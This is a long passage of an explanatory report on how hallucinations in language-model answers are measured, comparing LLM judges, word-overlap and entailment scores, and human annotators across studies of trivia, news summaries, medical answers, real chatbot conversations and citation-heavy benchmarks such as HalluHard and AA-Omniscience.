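Two of the judges, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, had also generated some of the answers, but neither missed hallucinations most often in its own answers. Under the second definition, Gemma missed 33% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 28% in Llama's and 40% in Mistral's. Llama missed 63% in its own, 51% in Gemma's and 76% in Mistral's. Results from two small models can't establish whether larger judges favour their own answers.

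### Removing the extra detail

If true but unsupported details cause the false alarms, deleting those details should remove many of the alarms. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had judged sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one to its core by deleting words, without adding or changing any. One original answer, for example, named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel and then described its plot and reputation. Human auditors compared the short versions with the originals and rejected two, leaving 138.

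Deleting the extra detail cut the average answer from 48 words to 16. Using the first definition, GPT-5 mini flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the short ones (23.2%). The deletion removed 45 false alarms and created 4 new ones, so extra detail was a major cause of the false alarms, but it doesn't explain the 32 among the short answers.

Some of the original flags may have been right. One of the ten published examples describes "certain primates" as incredibly adept at mimicking human speech. Apes and monkeys are poor at it, but both annotators accepted the answer. Shortening the answer removed this false claim along with the harmless detail, so part of the drop could come from deleting real errors.

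### Word overlap and entailment

The researchers also tested two older kinds of automatic label. The first uses an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the answer follows from the reference. This applies the faithfulness rule in its strictest form. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the model flagged 96% of the 900 answers. It caught nearly all the hallucinations but also flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers, and its kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05.

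ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, erred in the opposite direction. With cutoffs tuned on other answers from the same models, it missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations but flagged only 63 sound answers. Its kappa was between 0.35 and 0.47.

This seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Progress*, in which ROUGE caught nearly all the wrong answers but also flagged many right ones. The cutoffs explain most of the difference. That study counted an answer as hallucinated if its overlap with the reference was below 0.3, and other tests of detectors have used 0.5. The tuned cutoffs here were between 0.03 and 0.10. A high cutoff flags correct answers for being longer than the reference, while a very low one passes wrong answers that share a few words with it. Even the best cutoff for each model's answers gave a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48, so no cutoff makes word overlap a good substitute for a judge with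 suitable instructions.

### How far these results apply

The reference labels come from one person. The two annotators disagreed on 9.7% of the answers they shared, and at least one of them must have been wrong each time. If half of those mistakes were the primary annotator's, a perfect judge would reach a kappa of about 0.90, so the judges' scores of up to 0.75 are probably a little too low. The researchers didn't record how often the annotators looked beyond the reference.

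All the answers were in English and came from small models, and the questions had short references. Larger models could make subtler mistakes in the details they add. The study describes no search tool for the judges, so they apparently had to check added details from memory, while the annotators could look them up.

The researchers capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens, depending on the model, and 258 answers broke off at the limit. Even within this narrow range, under the second definition, the three best judges disagreed with the first annotator more often on longer answers. They disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens, and 20% to 23% of cut-off answers. The second annotator's agreement with the first fell less, from a kappa of 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75 on cut-off ones, while the three judges' kappa fell from about 0.80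 to between 0.53 and 0.58. Many everyday chatbot answers are several times longer than the answers in this test.

### Checking a judge on a small sample

Valjakka and colleagues recommend testing a judge against a small set of human labels before using it, and making sure the annotators apply the intended definition. Several recent studies have run such checks, and their judges did well.

Fujikawa and Sato report that their labelling method agreed with human labels on 95.3% of TruthfulQA answers. To reduce errors from incomplete references, they had GPT-5 mini use its own knowledge to recheck each answer it had marked as hallucinated, and they discarded the answer if the second check found it factual. Removing these disputed answers makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also makes the test easier, because the hardest cases are the most likely to be discarded.

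*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a judge with two human annotators who used the same written criteria on 150 examples. The judge agreed with each annotator (kappa 0.799 and 0.860) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.792).

Checks against human labels can also show which of a judge's labels to trust. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucinations in computer code, the judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses, with a kappa of 0.91. The published rates imply that it found 42 of 45 hallucinations and raised 5 false alarms. Many of its mistakes involved a real software package with an invented function. On the 42 responses that the judge and the humans both labelled as hallucinated, they agreed on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time, so the researchers treat their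 results by type as rough.

The process for settling the human labels probably raised the 94% agreement somewhat. The labellers first worked without seeing the judge's output, then reviewed only the responses where their labels differed from the judge's. This review can increase agreement by correcting human mistakes, but it misses any mistakes the labellers and the judge both made.

### Were the human labels wrong?

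A judge that is more careful than the annotators will appear wrong whenever it corrects them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested this idea on 235 news summaries from the QAGS-C dataset and 1,600 from SummEval. Three experts had judged every summary, but the two datasets combine their judgements differently. In QAGS-C, a summary counts as hallucinated if most of the experts rejected at least one of its sentences. In SummEval, a summary counts as sound only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency.

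The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary against its article. Each gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first unsupported words it found, if any.
2. The researchers collected the summaries on which the two models and the original label did not all agree. There were 41 in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. They worked separately but could see the original label and both models' reasons and quotations.
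4. They discussed their differences. If they still disagreed, the majority of five votes decided: the original label, the two models and the two reviewers.

When both models disagreed with the original label, the final decision matched the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. The models' accuracy rose under the new labels, but the new SummEval figures are estimates, because the researchers assumed that the 142 cases they hadn't reviewed would turn out like the 100 they had.

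| Model | QAGS-C, original labels | QAGS-C, new labels | SummEval, original labels | SummEval, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The main objection is that reviewers who read a model's reasons may simply follow them. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons and quotations can influence reviewers' decisions. Counts for the 141 reviewed cases, calculated from their published percentages, show a strong pattern.

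| Models that quoted unsupported words | Cases | Final label "hallucinated" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 43 (98%) |
| One | 57 | 51 (89%) |
| Neither | 40 | 13 (33%) |

Reviewers nearly always accepted a flag from one model, even though the other model had flagged nothing. The flags may have been right, since a single real error makes a summary hallucinated and quoting the error makes it easy to find. Reviewers may also have been persuaded because the accusations were specific. The experts' original labels came without explanations, so reviewers saw only the models' arguments. Repeating the study with the reasons hidden from some reviewers would help distinguish these possibilities.

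Other parts of the procedure also favour the models. If the reviewers remained split and the models agreed with each other, the models' two votes outweighed the original label. Nobody reviewed the summaries where the label and both models agreed, so any mistake all three shared still counts as correct. Before discussion, the reviewers agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. But they called most of the cases hallucinated, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.57 if each reviewer used the labels about as often as they appear in the final results.

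It's still likely that some of the original labels were wrong. The reviewers overturned 27 "hallucinated" labels in cases where neither model had quoted anything, so they could not have been swayed by a model's output flagging an error. Most of these were in SummEval, where one expert's slightly lower score is enough to mark a summary as hallucinated. Re-checks of RAGTruth and fact-checking benchmarks also found many wrong labels, though models helped to choose what people reviewed there too. The scores should probably rise, but it's less certain by how much.

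### How OpenAI checks its factuality graders

AI developers face the same problem when they measure how often a new model makes things up. They publish the results in system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access extracted claims from answers to typical ChatGPT requests and marked the errors. People judged the extracted claims independently and agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grading model tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

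This supports the view that a model with a search tool can be a better fact-checker than a person, but the check has gaps. The people judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so any errors it left out were not tested. Only disagreements were inspected, so mistakes that the grader and the people shared would again be missed. The card's discussion of hallucinations gives no sample size or kappa.

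The 25% disagreement is also large compared with the share of claims that the grader marked as wrong, which was 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for GPT-5 in reasoning mode. If the sample had resembled o3's ordinary answers, people would have had to reject at least 14% of the claims that the grader accepted to produce that much disagreement. The sample may well have contained more errors than usual, but readers can't work out the grader's error rate from the 75% agreement without knowing the sample's make-up.

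The same card describes a second test, in which o3 lists the claims in an answer and checks them online in batches of ten. o3 graded both its own answers and GPT-5's, and found over five times as many errors in its own. Any bias towards its own answers would have made that gap smaller.

More recent reports give less information about the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers three sets of deliberately difficult requests: those that depend heavily on facts, those where users had reported errors, and those on medicine, law and finance. As measured by a grader with web access, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial requests and about 30% fewer on the others. The hallucination section gives no figure for agreement between the grader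 and people.

A grader's mistakes can distort such comparisons in either direction. Suppose the true share of wrong claims falls from 10% to 4%, a drop of 60%. A grader that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims would report a fall from 13.5% to 8.4%, a drop of 38%. The improvement looks smaller because the number of false alarms barely changes while real errors become rarer.

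Missed errors can have the opposite effect if the newer model's mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a grader has no false alarms but catches 90% of the old model's errors and only 60% of the new one's. If the true error rate falls from 10% to 6%, the measured rate falls from 9% to 3.6%, which is a 60% improvement instead of the real 40%. A check of the grader against human labels would therefore have to cover answers from both models, and a figure from an older model's card may no longer apply.

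For the user-flagged conversations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI measured both whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. The second measure depends less on a grader's ability to find mistakes, because a person has already pointed to one, though users can be wrong too. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the reported errors. The card's hallucination section doesn't explain how OpenAI identified errors in the new answers or report how often those judgments matched human labels. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), also pointed out that the card does not always properly explain how its evaluations worked.

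## Errors that readers miss: medical answers and fluent text

The people who checked OpenAI's grader judged claims that a model had already picked out. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about a sick child has to notice the doubtful claim first, usually among many correct ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), an annotator checking medical answers missed, on average, about four in five of the errors that later reviewers confirmed.

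### From first reading to final verdict

The study covers 541 answers to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infections. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 wrote 401 of the answers without being told to make mistakes. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 from a prompt designed to make it insert a factual error, so the collection mixes natural and induced hallucinations.

The labelling had three stages:

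1. Twenty annotators shared the first pass: six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical professionals. They rated each answer as a whole, then judged it section by section. A section is roughly a paragraph, and the average answer had eight. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew.
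2. GPT-5 read the sections that contained claims and gave a short reason whenever it found a factual problem.
3. Two groups of adjudicators reviewed 834 sections that showed some sign of an error. One group consisted of 21 medical experts, recruited as general practitioners, who answered from their own knowledge. The other consisted of 156 fact-checkers, who had to find a relevant web page and copy out the sentences that best supported their verdict. Both groups saw the earlier comments.

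An error could be a false statement or a misleading level of certainty, risk or urgency. The first-pass annotators had disagreed with each other on 402 of the 834 sections. GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. A further 35 came from answers with planted errors that both the annotators and GPT-5 had missed. Annotators had flagged an error in the last eight, but GPT-5 had not.

### What the first pass missed

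The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and no error in 120. In the other 22, two experts gave different verdicts. The fact-checkers found errors in 596 sections and none in 172, and disagreed on the other 66.

Cecil and Freedman combined these verdicts with the sections where all first-pass annotators agreed, then scored everyone against the result. The last two rows of the table give the median of nine new runs, and nobody adjudicated the flags from those runs.

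| Who looked for errors | Recall, medical experts' verdicts | Precision, medical experts' verdicts | Recall, fact-checkers' verdicts | Precision, fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% | 35% | 75% |
| Students | 22% | 89% | 23% | 80% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% | 11% | 65% |
| All first-pass annotators | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
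| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 82% | 74% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 83% | 65% | 81% |

The original GPT-5 run had an advantage because its flags determined much of what the adjudicators saw. The new runs found fewer of the confirmed errors than the original did, but still far more than a typical annotator. The medical experts also found errors in about 173 of the 242 adjudicated sections that GPT-5 had not flagged.

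Many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their first judgements, the medical experts said a section contained false information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

Part of the gap comes from different instructions. First-pass annotators did not have to verify citations, while the medical experts' instructions listed nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. Some comments were also about missing information, which was outside the original task. Of the sections that the medical experts judged erroneous, 21% had comments about citations and 22% had comments about missing information. Even if the first pass had caught none of these sections, excluding them all would raise an average annotator's recall from 21% to only about 37%.

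Cecil and Freedman also tried the method on MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers labeled by experts. Medical adjudicators reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had not, and found errors in 51. One answer described bleeding after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, as normal, which the adjudicator called a major error. Another said the patient's feet would be placed in stirrups, which was a minor error. Cecil and Freedman defined error more broadly than MedExpert did, so not all 51 are mistakes by the original annotators. Re-checks of RAGTruth also found many missed spans, though those reviewers had the source document to check against.

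### Why a majority vote makes this worse

In the TRIVIA+ example, taking the majority of three votes raised accuracy because each annotator was usually right. But in Cecil and Freedman's study, an annotator looking at a section with an error usually passes it. Suppose that each annotator catches 21% of errors, independently of the others:

| Number of annotators | Errors that a majority flags | Errors that at least one flags |
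|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 11% | 51% |
| 5 | 7% | 69% |

Additional annotators find more errors, but taking a majority vote then discards most of them. The same problem appears in the actual labels, where all annotators reported an error in only six of the 1,741 sections that had claims and at least two annotators.

Sending every flag to an adjudicator avoids this loss, but it can't recover an error that nobody flagged. In 424 of the 834 sections, no first-pass annotator reported an error, so no way of counting their votes could have found one. At least 282 of these 424 sections contain errors by the medical experts' judgement, even if every section the experts rejected or split on is among the 424. The same calculation for the fact-checkers gives at least 186. Errors that both the annotators and GPT-5 overlooked are mostly still missing from the final labels, so the true recall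 of both is probably lower than the table shows.

Unanimous agreement among annotators is also a poor test for a detector. On the sections where all first-pass annotators agreed, GPT-5's precision was 2%. The same flags had a precision of 90% when scored against adjudicated labels.

### Why the adjudicators disagreed

The medical experts and the fact-checkers disagreed on 27% of the sections. In two thirds of these cases, the medical experts saw an error and the fact-checkers did not. Their agreement was only 0.18 on a version of Cohen's kappa for comparing groups.

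Members of the same group disagreed too. Two medical experts reviewed each of 114 sections and agreed on 81%. But they answered "error" so often that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, and their alpha works out to about 0.15.

Annotators disagreed partly over what counted as evidence. A chatbot was asked whether Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers, and it answered that it can. A first-pass annotator objected. The fact-checker searched the websites of major clinics, found no mention of lasting fatigue and concluded that the claim was made up. The medical expert accepted it as a possible complication for some people. The page the fact-checker cited lists the most common symptoms and some serious complications, so a less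 common complication's absence from the page is weak evidence against it.

Adjudicators could also agree on the verdict for different reasons. One answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of standard calories, and recommended Glucerna, a drink for people with diabetes, as a formula for cystic fibrosis. Both adjudicators found a major error. The fact-checker objected partly to the calorie figure, citing a children's hospital that recommends 30% to 50% more than other teenagers need. The medical expert thought the figure was about right for many children and objected to other parts of the section. A single "error" label for the whole section doesn't show this disagreement.

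Cecil and Freedman point out that they cannot distinguish real differences of opinion in their data from slips such as clicking the wrong button. Extra adjudicators would help with the slips but couldn't settle whether a hospital's web page should outweigh a doctor's experience.

### Experts, laypeople and language models on one task

An earlier paper, *MEDHALU* by Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, tested 30 medical experts, 30 laypeople and three language models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2) on the same task of spotting hallucinated answers to health questions. It came out as a preprint in September 2024 and at the ICWSM conference in 2026, but the models are much older than the conference date suggests.

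The researchers induced the hallucinations by giving GPT-3.5 a question and its correct answer and telling it to write a plausible but wrong answer. One of the resulting answers gives cold air and too many dairy products as causes of pneumonia. About 74% of the answers in the full set are meant to be hallucinated.

The human test used 500 answers in ten batches of 50. Three experts and three laypeople judged each batch. They had two hours per batch, or a little over two minutes per answer. The experts all had a degree in health or medicine but were not necessarily practising doctors.

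The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers. Each of the three columns covers one collection of questions. LiveQA's questions came from the public and are much longer than those in the other two collections.

| Evaluator | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
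| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The experts did best on all three sets, while the laypeople did no better than a coin toss on LiveQA. Even the experts were right on only 59% of the LiveQA answers, less than the roughly 71% they would have gotten by calling every answer hallucinated.

Some of the labels may be wrong. One question was about the damage hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, and the answer marked as hallucinated reads, "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." The answer is vague, but nothing in it is clearly false. Answers of this type, which conflict with the question or fail to address it, make up about a quarter of the set. The instructions for the language models defined this type as answers that deviate from the correct answer, but did not include the correct answer.

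Agarwal and colleagues also report an average kappa of 0.83 as evidence that the experts agreed with the intended labels. With this mix of answers, a kappa that high would require the experts to match the labels on about 93% of answers. Their accuracy was at most 81%, so the two results must come from different calculations.

In Cecil and Freedman's newer results, a model did better than experts, the opposite of what MedHalu found. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors that medical adjudicators confirmed, compared with 12% for the medical professionals in the first pass. Unlike MedHalu, the newer study had no group drawn from the general public, asked for errors in single sections of long answers, and took most of its answers from models that had not been told to make mistakes. GPT-4's poor result in MedHalu is weak evidence about current models, but the newer results don't show that GPT-5 would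 beat doctors who had time to research each claim.

The two studies' findings about expertise may be compatible. The experts in MedHalu reported using both their own knowledge and trusted health websites. The medical professionals in the newer study did not have to look anything up, and they found fewer errors than the students and AI researchers, who had to. These groups also read different sections, so the comparison between them is rough.

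### Why fluent text escapes notice

Readers can approve of an answer as a whole and still miss errors in its parts. Most of the longer answers that Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated fully accurate had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half of their sections. Across all the answers, the correlation between the overall rating and the share of sections with errors was only −0.39.

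An error is easier to accept when it appears in a familiar phrase. One answer said that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can cause poor absorption of food and greasy stools. Doctors group the two together as inflammatory bowel disease, but ulcerative colitis affects the colon, which food reaches after most absorption has happened, and usually doesn't cause these problems. A medical expert first accepted the section, then read GPT-5's objection and wrote, "I was initially wrong".

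In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how readers respond to errors of different sizes. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. For the question of what colour the sun looks from space, the correct answer was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet and the obvious one was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

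In the study, 419 participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. About half saw every answer beside a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

On average, readers could tell the three types of answer apart, and answer type had a large effect on ratings (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 0.59). But they still rated the subtle fabrications above the middle of the scale. The warning slightly reduced belief in false answers without making readers doubt correct ones. It lowered ratings by 0.16 points for subtle fabrications and 0.26 for obvious ones, and the partial eta squared for the difference in its effect across answer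 types was 0.01.

A conversational style can also make a chatbot's false statements more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information back, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got the information in a more conversational style found it more credible.

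The experiment supports the idea that presentation can hide errors, but a conversational style is only one part of presentation. A dry encyclopedia entry can be just as fluent as a friendly reply. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar effect for warmth, another aspect of style. A warm chatbot made people agree more with its incorrect answers.

### Requiring evidence

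Annotators who must produce a source have a reason to check statements that merely sound right. Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers said in 35% of their first judgements that they could not decide without research. The medical experts said so in 12% of theirs, but their instructions were to answer from what they already knew.

The first-pass researchers and students had to provide only one source for a whole answer, and they still missed most errors. An annotator can cite a source that supports the general topic and leave a wrong dose or symptom unchecked. Asking for a source for each claim would fix this but take more time. Annotators would also need a separate label for claims on which they found nothing, since the fever example shows how easily they can mark a claim false just because they found no source for it.

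Giving ordinary readers a way to check an answer does not ensure that they will use it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before going on, and others could click if they wanted to. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, but those who chose to may have been more sceptical to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole drop. Yazan and colleagues also found that some users always check facts and others never do, which limits what an optional tool can achieve.

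### Showing candidate errors without steering the reader

With a list of possible errors, annotators don't have to notice everything themselves. GPT-5's flags added 389 sections to the adjudicators' pool, and annotators caught many errors that GPT-5 had missed, so using both sources works better than using either alone.

A reviewer may accept a persuasive suggestion that is wrong. Reviewers of news summaries may have followed a model's reasons in this way. The medical study allows a closer look because it recorded the experts' opinions before and after they considered the comments.

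| Medical expert's first judgement | Share of all judgements | Became "error" after the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Major or minor error | 65% | Already an error |
| Needs research | 12% | Nearly all |
| No error | 22% | About a third |

The comments raised the share of judgements that counted as errors from 65% to about 85%. The expert who reconsidered ulcerative colitis was probably right to do so, but other changes are hard to interpret because the second question was how experts would judge the section "assuming the comments are correct". An expert who had just said that a section needed research could therefore answer "error" without believing the comment. All but two of the "needs research" judgements changed to "error" on the second question.

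The fact-checkers, who had to look for evidence themselves, confirmed 75% of the first-pass annotators' flags, while the medical experts confirmed 87%. Cecil and Freedman suggest that comments may have influenced the medical experts more, or that the experts recognized problems that fact-checkers could not find in published sources. Both groups confirmed 90% of GPT-5's flags, which is hard to explain if the medical experts simply accepted whatever they read.

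The experts' first judgements were not fully independent either. They read in the question that some reviewers had noticed issues with the section, and they could change their answers after reading the comments. Someone had flagged nearly every section they saw, so the study can't show how often they would find fault with an ordinary section.

Researchers could measure this by including sections that nobody had flagged. They could also add a few deliberately wrong comments to see how often adjudicators reject a bad suggestion, and lock each adjudicator's first answer before showing the comments to record what they noticed unaided.

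## Where hallucinations occur in real conversations and difficult subjects

Cecil and Freedman picked cystic fibrosis and children's infections in advance, so their labels can't show which subjects chatbots hallucinate about most. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Yujie Ren, Niklas Gruhlke and Anne Lauscher labelled 400 real conversations by hand and calculated a hallucination rate for each topic.

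### Labelling real conversations

Ren and colleagues selected and then labelled conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million exchanges between people and 25 language models from April to August 2023.

The researchers kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies. They removed duplicates, unsafe material and anything with redacted text, such as personal names, and accepted only questions of 3 to 156 words. This left about 48,000 conversations, which they grouped by the meaning of the first question. They dropped groups that were mainly requests for stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively, which left 24 topics. They then took the most typical conversations from each topic, in proportion to the topic's size.

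Three annotators with computing backgrounds independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. Agreement was moderate (Fleiss's kappa = 0.591). One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone.

The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies, or 31.4%. Of these, 157 conflicted with known facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with something the model had already written. Including conflicts with the user's request stretches the usual meaning of "hallucination". For example, one user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, which the annotators labelled a hallucination because it didn't answer the question. Factual conflicts alone occurred in 19.6% of the replies.

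| Topic (9 of the 24) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and numbers | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Grammar and language correction | 40% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0% |

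Ren and colleagues suggest that the models were weak at calculation and at reasoning about time. But the models may have failed on questions about dates simply because they didn't know the current date. The most common words in those questions include "today", "current", "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so many users were probably asking for the date. A model can only guess it unless it has a clock or receives the date with the question.

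The rates for single topics are rough because the 800 replies are spread over 24 topics, or about 33 each on average. With 33 replies, a measured rate of 60% is consistent with a true rate of about 43% to 75%, and a measured 36% with about 22% to 53%. Mathematics probably had a higher rate than business emails, but there are too few replies to tell whether its rate was higher than medicine's.

The selection rules also affected the results. Filtering out redacted names probably removed many questions about particular people, a subject on which models often invent details. The length limit excluded most requests to work from a pasted document, as in RAGTruth. Hallucination rates in RAGTruth also varied considerably by task. Five of the 24 topic names mention AI, which suggests that many users were testing the chatbots rather than using them for work.

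Ren and colleagues then asked six open models to find the hallucinated replies. The best, Qwen-3-32B, reached an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.48 for flagging every reply. Majority votes among several models did no better than Qwen alone, apparently because the models often made the same mistakes. Five of the six models had lower F1 scores when they were shown the first exchange while judging the second.

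GPT-4 appeared in only five conversations, while Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, appeared in 46% of them. The rates therefore mostly describe models that few people still use.

### HalluHard: long answers with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested newer models on harder questions. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, for three replies in total. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

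An automatic judge then checks the replies on law, research and medicine:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. The system downloads the most relevant pages and PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words from them.
4. GPT-5 mini decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

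One hallucinated claim cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it says the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would have missed the error.

For coding, the judge reads the whole response and counts it as hallucinated if it contains even one software package, installation command or function that doesn't exist.

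People checked a small sample of the judge's work. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours on more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the support decisions. In law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on support. That person reviewed the judge's verdicts instead of labelling claims from scratch, which may have raised the agreement. The published checks don't cover medicine or coding.

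Most disagreements between the judge and the human annotator were about how strict to be. The judge rejected one reference because it gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645, while the annotator accepted it. A true statement with a slightly wrong citation can therefore count as a hallucination. In other cases, the judge was too lenient.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

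| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Without search, Claude had to cite specialized documents from memory, and it failed whenever the citation or any part of the claim was wrong or unsupported. The 85.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that most of its medical statements were false.

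All 15 configurations without search had higher hallucination rates in research and medicine than in law and coding. With search, Claude's rates in the four fields were within four percentage points of each other, so the ranking of subjects depends partly on the tools a model has. Adding search barely changed GPT-5.2's rate in law and slightly raised Claude's rate in coding.

Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing misdescribed ones. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%, and most of the claims that remained unsupported cited a real source. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results.

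Hallucination rates rose as conversations went on in law, research and medicine. Each new reply draws on the whole conversation, including the model's own mistakes. In research conversations without search, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the largest share, 34 of 166. These repeated references may explain only part of the rise, because follow-up questions could also be harder than opening ones. In coding, rates fell as conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

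Fan and colleagues also tested when models decline to answer, using 350 short questions. Some were about obscure but real artworks and papers, and others were about things the researchers had made up, such as "Mount Everbriar". The models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that models guess about obscure works because the training data contains some information about them, but not enough to answer correctly. A test that uses only invented subjects could therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

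### AA-Omniscience: short factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with shorter answers, which the researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, uses to compare models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers kept those that were difficult for leading models. The instructions tell the model that it is better to say it doesn't know than to give a wrong answer.

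Another language model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of its benchmark, which drops questions that had become too easy or were public, adds new ones and revises faulty ones. Models answer 3,000 questions once each, without search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

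The results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page include three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79%.
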